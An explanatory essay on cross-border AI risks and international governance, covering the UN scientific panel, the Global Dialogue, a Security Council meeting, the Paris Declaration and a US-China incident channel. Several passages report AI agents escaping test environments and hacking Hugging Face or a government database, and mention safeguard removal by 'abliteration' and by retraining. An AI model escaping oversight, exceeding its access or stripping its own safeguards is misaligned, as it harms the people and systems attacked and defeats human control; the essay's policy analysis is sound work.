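# Cross-border AI risks: concentrated capability, shared supply chains, global spread, and the case for international forums

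## How AI risks cross borders and where a national regulator runs out of power

A cross-border AI risk is one whose source, path or remedy lies at least partly outside the country that would suffer the harm. The harm may be small. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian regional mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but a court would first have had to decide whether it had jurisdiction and whose law applied. At the other extreme, an AI-assisted attack on power grids, or a military system that escalates a conflict by itself, could do more damage than any single state could repair.

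Three of these risks recur in arguments over international AI policy. The first is the concentration of most of the world's advanced models, expertise and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI) in a small number of firms and states. The second is dependence on a supply chain with chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that one firm or government can interrupt them for everyone. The third is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developers to other firms, states and individuals, some of whom intend harm. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers all three. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its 40 experts serve independently of governments and companies, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel found that most member states depend on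 AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

### From chip to user

In Tran's example, a chatbot gives medical advice in a Southeast Asian country. A local firm builds it on a model from an American company such as Meta, which has released several of its Llama models for download. The chatbot has passed through four jurisdictions before any patient uses it.

| Step | What happens | Whose law applies |
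|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, in California, designs the processor | United States |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands and European Union |
| Manufacture | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips | Taiwan |
| Data centre | An American operator installs thousands of chips in, say, Texas | United States |
| Training | The developer feeds the model data for weeks or months, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | United States |
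| Release | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | United States |
| Use | The local firm adapts the model and offers it to patients | The firm's and patients' own country |

Practice is messier than the right-hand column shows. Governments restrict what leaves their territory, mainly through export controls, which ban the transfer of goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence for it. A data centre in Europe may also be subject to US law if an American company runs it. This legal reach causes friction. In late 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns over a US data access law, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law*.

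If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient's government can pursue the local firm. Tran writes that the law is unsettled on whether that government can hold the American developer responsible.

How a model is released affects how much control its developer keeps. Meta's model in this example is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse or cut a user off. Many frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, are closed.

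### Three examples and a test

A government that can cut users off from AI models also has power over foreign governments. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American developer received an export control order on 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers to be sure it complied. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the American use of export controls.

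The shutdown did not cut off every user. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), about 200 organisations had early access to a preview of Mythos, and two American firms among them, Dragos and Cisco, kept it. The same article reports that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The US Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026).

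To illustrate the supply chain risk, suppose an earthquake closes TSMC's most advanced factories for six months. Work on new data centres in Frankfurt and Mumbai stops for lack of chips. Existing data centres keep running, but their operators cannot expand them and struggle to replace failed parts. The damage builds up over months, whereas the June order took effect the same day.

Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model, trains it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to break into a hospital network in another country. The group, the model's developer and the hospital may fall under three different governments.

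The case for UN-centred cooperation in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) starts from the premise that no single country can address global challenges alone. For AI that is true of some risks and false of others. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Can the regulator reach the source of the harm?
2. If not, can it cut its own country's exposure at a bearable cost?
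3. Would its precautions still work if other states took none?

A biased hiring tool can be an easy case for a national regulator. Suppose a French company sells French employers software that ranks job applicants, and the software marks women down. The authorities can demand the company's records, fine it and order it to stop, and rejected applicants can sue in French courts. Because the company is in France, none of this depends on what other states do. Opaque models may still leave applicants without enough evidence to prove their case, a problem that Tran stresses even for domestic disputes, but this is a defect in French law that the French parliament can fix.

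Lost access is a harder case. No European official could overrule the US Commerce Department in June 2026. European governments could have limited their exposure by running an open-weight model on their own servers, and that fallback would have worked even if no other state had one. A contract with a second American developer would have helped less, since Washington could send it the same order. The drawbacks of the fallback are the expense and having to make do with a weaker model. A slightly weaker model is good enough for drafting letters. But Anthropic restricted the Mythos preview because the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and an agency that wants to find such holes before attackers do may have no good substitute.

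If a chip factory in Taiwan closes, a foreign government cannot order its Taiwanese owner to reopen it, and could not have ordered the owner to build a spare one elsewhere. The government can stockpile chips, which delays the shortage by months, or subsidise a leading-edge factory at home, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and still need machines from ASML. A stockpile is useful whether or not other countries have one, but if every government starts hoarding at the first sign of trouble, the shortage arrives sooner and does more harm.

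In the case of the downloaded model, the hospital's government can't reach the attackers or the developer, and copies of the model are already on machines around the world. The government can still require hospitals to patch their software and keep offline backups, which give partial protection regardless of what other states do. It can also forbid its own developers to publish the weights of a high-risk system, which here means one whose misuse or failure could cause severe harm at scale (the EU's AI Act uses the term in a different, legal sense). But this ban achieves little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model the following month.

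*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects three reasons researchers usually give for favouring international agreements over domestic regulation alone: AI harms cross borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance will probably take cooperation along a global hardware supply chain. The list omits an important factor, how hard it is for a country to protect itself, since a country does not need a treaty for a foreign harm it can easily guard against.

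### The weakest link, the best effort and the sum of all efforts

Economists who study public goods have long considered whether one state's carelessness can undo another's precautions. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Everyone therefore has a reason to let others pay. Within a country, the state can respond by taxing people, but no world government can tax countries, so they supply global public goods voluntarily or go without.

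The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the outcome. He had developed the same categories in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

The supply of a "weakest link" good depends on the least careful participant. If smallpox survives in one country, every other country has to keep vaccinating. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this category, because a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone, and he expects states to respond by underspending on prevention and stockpiling vaccines instead. A "single best effort" good depends on the most capable participant. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. Anomaly (2009) notes in a review that the book's more dramatic example is a system to deflect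 an asteroid. An "aggregate efforts" good, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depends on the total contribution, regardless of who makes it.

Suppose states can either supply a good or not, at a cost *C*, and let *B*₁ be the benefit to the country that gains most. If *B*₁ is greater than *C*, that country will probably pay for the good by itself. If *B*₁ is smaller than *C* but the benefits to all countries together exceed *C*, the good is worth having but no country will pay for it alone, so states have to coordinate. Coordination can come close to failing even when the benefits are large. The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $100 million beyond ordinary disease control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet by Barrett's account it nearly collapsed.

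The right remedy also depends on the category. Barrett thinks treaties can help with aggregate-effort problems but may be the wrong tool for weakest-link problems, where success requires every state to take part.

Of the AI risks, diffusion looks most like a weakest-link problem, because the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model determines whether the public can download it. It differs from smallpox eradication in two ways. First, eradication required action in the poorest countries, whereas keeping a frontier model's weights off the internet requires action only in countries where somebody can train or steal such a model. There are few of these, at least until the capability spreads. Second, eradication is all or nothing, but delaying diffusion is useful in itself because each month gives defenders time to repair their software.

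Supply-chain resilience is closer to an aggregate effort, because spare factories and stocks add up wherever they are. But chips are private goods, so a chip that goes to one buyer is not available to another. Capacity also does not add up across different production steps. Ten idle factories are no help if the only supplier of a machine they need has stopped work.

Of these risks, concentrated capability fits the idea of a global public good least well. A single capable state could test frontier models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results for everyone, which would be a best effort in Barrett's sense. Access to the models is different. In Anomaly's summary, everyone benefits from a best effort "in the absence of exclusion mechanisms", and an export control order is an exclusion mechanism. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people can share at once but that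 its owner can shut people out of. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples. Anomaly also complains that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover human rights and bans on cloning, where people disagree about what they want. The same caution applies to AI, because a dispute over who may use Mythos is about distribution, and calling AI a global public good does not settle it.

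### When one remedy feeds another risk

Spreading AI capability more widely would reduce dependence, but it also makes misuse harder to contain. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes this trade-off for open-weight models. A government that runs one keeps its sensitive data in the country, and the developer cannot revoke access. But because users run the model themselves, the developer also cannot see what they do with it or intervene when someone abuses it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. Closed models give outsiders no control and give the developer the most power to limit misuse, though the panel judges even that power insufficient at present.

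The June 2026 order shows the conflict from the other side. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about misuse, specifically a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the technique narrow and said that other public models could do what it had unlocked. The order also cut off an agency that helps defend European networks. The headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) describes the episode as a "wake-up call". A government that agreed might well turn to open-weight models, and its money would help spread the kind of capability that Washington had tried to hold back.

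Safety research has a similar problem. Some of it advances AI capabilities or requires advanced systems, so a state that shares its safety work may also give away something dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement".

A country can reduce the risks of depending on foreign suppliers in some ways that don't help attackers, such as stockpiling chips and keeping offline backups. A contract requiring a developer to warn foreign public agencies before cutting them off wouldn't help attackers either, if the developer's government allowed it. The conflict between reducing dependence and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities is hard to resolve when a country can end its dependence only by holding such a capability itself.

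Proposals for managing these risks fall into four broad families. The first is a multilateral forum, a standing body open to every country, in which states discuss, agree or oversee common measures. Its supporters want every country included because, as the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues, the rest of the world will not cooperate with rules that advanced economies write alone. The second starts with smaller agreements, among willing states or between the United States and China, in the hope that a few parties can more easily agree on how to verify that each side keeps its word and how to warn one another of serious AI incidents. The third is national control, in which the states that hold the chips and the frontier models use export controls and licences to decide who else may have them. The fourth, self-reliance and resilience, appeals most to middle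 powers, states with real economic or technical weight but no frontier AI industry on the American or Chinese scale. They would rather be able to withstand a cut-off or an attack than rely on a promise that none will come.

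## The case for a forum open to every state

At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley discussed what a small country can demand of a large AI company. She agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Mottley said small states "often do not have the opportunity to share perspective" on the rules that affect them.

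Supporters of a universal forum also start from the view that countries bearing the risks of AI should have a say in how others manage them. Barbados could demand a kill switch as a condition of sale, which would help if a model its government had bought misbehaved, but not if an agent attacked the bank from a server abroad. Rules in the developer's country might help with such an attack, but Barbadians have no vote there.

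Supporters also want facts from a source that no major power controls. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a United Nations release, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Most governments can't test a frontier model themselves. The developers that can test them have products to sell, and the United States and China are racing each other. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings about their own systems are a marketing stunt. An independent scientific body could tell governments whether to believe those warnings.

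*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that if states leave the rules to small clubs, the result will reflect the balance of power among a few AI actors. Countries that had no part in writing the rules also have less reason to follow them. Their refusal matters little while only a handful of states can build a dangerous model, but it matters more once a developer can set up in a country that has not agreed to the rules.

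Supporters often add that 118 countries have no part in AI governance. The number comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of an advisory body that Guterres convened. The advisers looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had joined none of them. Camelli and de Mooij still cited the figure in January 2026. It measures only participation in a sample of initiatives, not how much influence the participants had.

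### What resolution 79/325 set up

The UN now has two bodies meant to meet these demands. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the facts. The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The Assembly's rules allow no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, exclude UN employees, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa now hold the posts. The current terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent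 International Scientific Panel*.

The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can include a finding that safeguards lag behind capabilities, but not a recommendation that governments license developers. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, which makes it easier for rivals to accept the same findings because doing so commits nobody to a policy. In practice, it is hard to keep findings separate from policy advice. Members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio has called for the licensing of frontier AI in a briefing to the UN Security Council.

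The United States objected to the panel from the start. Speaking for Washington, Lovelace said that it "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. Guterres said three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The worry about authority is misplaced, because the panel has no power to inspect developers or bind states. The complaint about selection has more merit, since one official recommends the whole list.

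The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first full report in 2027. The preliminary report records how concentrated AI power is in a few firms and countries. It also warns that policymakers need scientific evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. A yearly report is too slow for that problem, so the panel also publishes shorter briefs. A September brief explained how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A November brief argued that countries should test AI systems in their own languages. Few developers have a commercial reason to do this for a language such as a Caribbean creole.

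The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, to hear the panel's findings and share experience. They do not draft treaties. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) criticises the first Dialogue for largely leaving out warfare. Neither body may deal with military AI, which explains that omission but not why domestic surveillance was also largely missing.

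The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That is hard to take literally, since they all sit in the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. But Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions for the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, which is unusual for a meeting on AI. They also note that the United States was absent.

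The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging social and economic effects, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills determine which countries benefit.
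- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- "No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone."

Hardly any government would object to these points. They leave open who should test a frontier model, what result should stop its release, and who should pay for the computing power that poorer countries lack. They also do not cover loss of control over advanced systems, which the Security Council discussed two weeks later.

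The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, have a harder job. They must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas" to contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the panel and the Dialogue during that review, in the session that opens in September 2027. Meanwhile, both bodies must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

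### The Security Council and the Bridgetown deadline

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the Council's work on peace and security should include AI because the technology makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

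Recent events helped the French argument. According to Stanciuc, Hugging Face's investigators had counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Bengio named three threats that called for international cooperation: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He told the UN Security Council that an AI acting independently of human control is a danger "that does not respect the borders we defend" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Misuse and loss of control are strong reasons for a universal forum, because every country has an interest in every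 developer's precautions. Concentration of power is a weaker reason, because the states that would have to give up power are the ones best placed to block a decision.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke, with proposals for common tests and incident reporting. The governments disagreed about whether to have common rules. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted a single set of global standards, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The United States and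 Russia can both veto Council resolutions, so for now the Council's power to bind states is of little use to supporters of common rules.

Guterres tried another approach two months later, at the summit the UN and Mottley's government held in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he called on states to develop "within the next year" a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone. In a Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's participants also urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the global South's AI capacity.

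It is unclear how much Guterres wants finished by November 2027. He told reporters the same day that the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on the framework, a far smaller request. A year might be enough to agree on a page of principles, but it is very little time to set up credible oversight of companies that operate mostly in the United States and China. No UN body yet has a mandate to negotiate such oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and at the time of the summit the UN had not chosen a successor.

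He had already urged the same framework on the General Assembly in September. There, President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that Washington would have no part in, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). AFP calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two AI superpowers compete. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in charge but had not yet been shut out.

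### China's alternative

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. It was still a proposal when President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

Supporters of a forum open to every state can point to China's argument at the Security Council, where Ambassador Fu Cong warned of major powers using AI for "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity". A second organisation with Chinese backing and an interest in open-source models appeals to governments that fear the United States will cut off their access to AI.

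The American objection to the UN panel, that authoritarian governments may steer it, applies more strongly to a new organisation founded and hosted by China. China has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, but as founder and host it could have much more influence over the staff, the agenda and the technical standards that members adopt. If the United States and its allies stayed out, the organisation would be another club, though larger than the G7 group of rich democracies.

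### Would every state agree only to platitudes?

When every state has to consent, the most reluctant one limits what they can agree on. Even the Center on International Cooperation, which is sympathetic to the Dialogue, acknowledges in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusivity that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes substantial agreement harder. The bland agreement in Geneva supports this.

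One reply is to open the forum to every state but limit the subjects it covers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They probably could, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. The convention has no system for checking that they comply, and a new promise about AI would not create one. Protecting children, a recurring theme in the co-chairs' summary, may be a better subject, because national laws on it differ and no great power's security depends on what the forum decides.

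Camelli and de Mooij would divide the labour between the OECD and the G7, which they concede can move faster on technical standards, and the UN, which would gather the scattered efforts into one framework. Its six annexes would range from the evaluation of frontier models to shared access to computing power. The two authors argue that cooperation on climate change, migration and health advanced only when states combined their efforts in a similar way. The climate example is less encouraging than it sounds, because nearly every state joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, yet global emissions kept rising for most of the next three decades.

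Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, are impatient with any further talk. They argue that researchers and civil society groups have already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the UN has no legal authority to turn a dialogue into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to press for mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines, and to give governments tools to use at home, such as standards for what public agencies may buy.

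Shared purchasing standards are the best answer to the lowest-common-denominator problem because they don't need American consent. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, can't dictate terms to OpenAI, but if a hundred governments put the same kill-switch clause in their contracts, a developer would have to accept it or lose those customers. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal to the Bridgetown summit, suggesting that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

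Even a hundred small customers negotiating together may need the product more than the developer needs them, and any of them can leave the group in return for a discount. A contract also works only if the developer is free to honour it. An American export control order would override a clause that promised to keep a model running in Barbados, though not one that let Barbados switch the model off.

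### More customers for the same few companies

A different criticism is that the UN is making concentration worse. Its scientific panel warns about the concentration of AI power, yet the UN also wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, funded by private investment. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that these aims conflict. Even if a local firm builds a data centre in the country, the country can still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models, so the same companies would control AI even as more people there used it.

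McNeil is especially wary of the panel's proposed remedy, a Global AI Fund that the UN would help run. If technology companies contribute computing time, models and training courses instead of money, the fund could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. This suspicion gained some support at the Bridgetown summit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said by video that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South, where Microsoft would be one of the companies selling it.

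The UN's defenders can answer that staying out doesn't make a country independent. A government with no trained staff and no computing power can't test a foreign model, negotiate over its terms or run an alternative. The co-chairs' summary calls for capacity and "not access alone", which at least attempts to meet the criticism. At the Security Council, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue recommended open-source tools as a way to distribute control, though these carry a risk of misuse because nobody can recall a model once it is released. McNeil accepts that the UN can't pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI, but asks it at least to stop treating wider adoption as a cure for concentration.

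McNeil is right on that point, but the fund could still do some good, depending on what it pays for. If it trains evaluators and helps a health ministry run an open-weight model on its own servers, the skills stay in the country when the donor leaves. Free credits for an American cloud service would eventually run out, and the ministry would then have to start paying or lose the systems it had built. The regional pools of processors that participants proposed in Bridgetown are a middle case, because member countries would decide who uses the machines but would still have to buy the chips from the same few suppliers.

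## The case for smaller agreements: willing states, or the United States and China

In a forum open to every state, one reluctant government can hold up all the others. Suppose each of 193 governments independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a certain safety rule. The chance that all of them accept is about one in 20,000. With nine governments it is 63 per cent, and with two it is 90 per cent. Real governments often follow their allies, so the odds for a large group are better than this, but a small group is still more likely to agree, which is why starting small is appealing.

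Some supporters of smaller agreements would start with the states and companies that already want common rules, while others would go straight to the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A rule that both countries kept would cover most of that computing power even if no other government signed it.

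Either way, the founders expect other countries to join later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Some two dozen states signed it in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. A small agreement on AI would probably need similar incentives to grow.

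### Nine states and nine companies in Paris

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face (United States), Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy) and Synthesia (United Kingdom).

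The signatories' first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It covers models that escape human control and misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results. This is the most useful part of the declaration for countries outside the group. A health ministry in Ghana, for example, could compare a British evaluation of one model with a Japanese evaluation of a rival product.

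In the second commitment, on accountability, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the ability to shut down any model they control, "including during training and internal use". The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from test environments, which are a form of internal use. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. The shutdown promise doesn't help with open-weight models that other people have downloaded. For those, the developers only acknowledged the risk that users will remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which finds and deletes the internal signal behind a model's refusals.

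The governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but this won't help foreign victims until a legislature acts. All the signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. How demanding this commitment is depends on the authority. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious authority is the US government. Its executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues point out.

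The third commitment, on information sharing, incident reporting and early warning, has the weakest wording. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They did not agree on who would warn whom, or how quickly. Governments did commit to offer secure channels for whistleblowers. The declaration has no deadline, budget or secretariat.

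The list does not include the United States, China, Germany, India, South Korea or the European Union. It also lacks Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese company. Those three developers and China's Zhipu had all joined the Frontier Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish how they would manage severe risks, at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The Paris list therefore has a narrower range of developers than the Seoul commitments did, although governments have now signed alongside them. The Paris Call for AI Security, which Macron promoted to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, had more signatories, so either others had joined by then or the call is a separate text.

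The American companies' signatures partly make up for Washington's absence. OpenAI and Anthropic can publish test results and work with outside evaluators without waiting for the White House to join, but not against its orders, as Anthropic learned in June.

Independent evaluation also costs money. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, one of the larger public efforts of its kind. Chatham House, a London think tank, estimates that major private labs spend more than that in a week.

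### The G7 and the testing network

The Paris signatories built on earlier efforts with overlapping members. The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7, and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can publish reports on how they apply the code, so the Paris group has a disclosure format that the industry already knows. However, political support for the process looks thin. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the texts that the leaders adopted at Evian in June did not mention the process.

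France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to the Evian summit, where leaders met industry executives over a working lunch days after Washington's order to Anthropic. The discussions covered incident sharing and supply-chain security. The written commitments were firmer on children, with coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material and a promise of age-appropriate AI systems.

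The G7's advantage over the Paris group is that it includes the United States. The Evian summit also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. But only four of the seven members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) later signed in Paris, and none of the five partners did.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States among its founding members. The Paris signatories want it to help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Results are hard to compare when testers use different methods. Suppose a British team finds that a model refuses 90 per cent of requests for help with a pathogen, and a Japanese team finds that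 it refuses 70 per cent. The British team may have asked more bluntly, or given up after fewer attempts. Until both use the same test, a regulator can't tell whether the model has improved, or whether it is safer than a competitor's.

The declaration also credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with helping to lay the groundwork, but doesn't repeat its terms. The call's contribution, judging by its name, was on control, which the signatories addressed in their promise on shutdown mechanisms and their interest in reporting "AI control incidents".

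### A channel between Washington and Beijing

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the testing network, and it did not sign in Paris. Trump and Xi have discussed AI directly at three meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

At the second meeting, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Officials had already held AI talks before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication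 between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and starts breaking into the networks of American power companies. American officials see an attack from Chinese servers and may conclude that Beijing ordered it. A prompt warning from Beijing, with technical details that help the power companies block the agent, could persuade Washington not to retaliate.

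For this to work, China would have to admit an embarrassing failure, and the United States would have to believe it. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message to avoid blame. The technical details would make the message more credible, because a lying government would be reluctant to tell the defenders how to stop its own attack.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out after the summit, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials will learn to ignore the messages if the threshold is too low, and the first warning may come after the damage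 if it is too high. Even if the channel works, the other side may not answer. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

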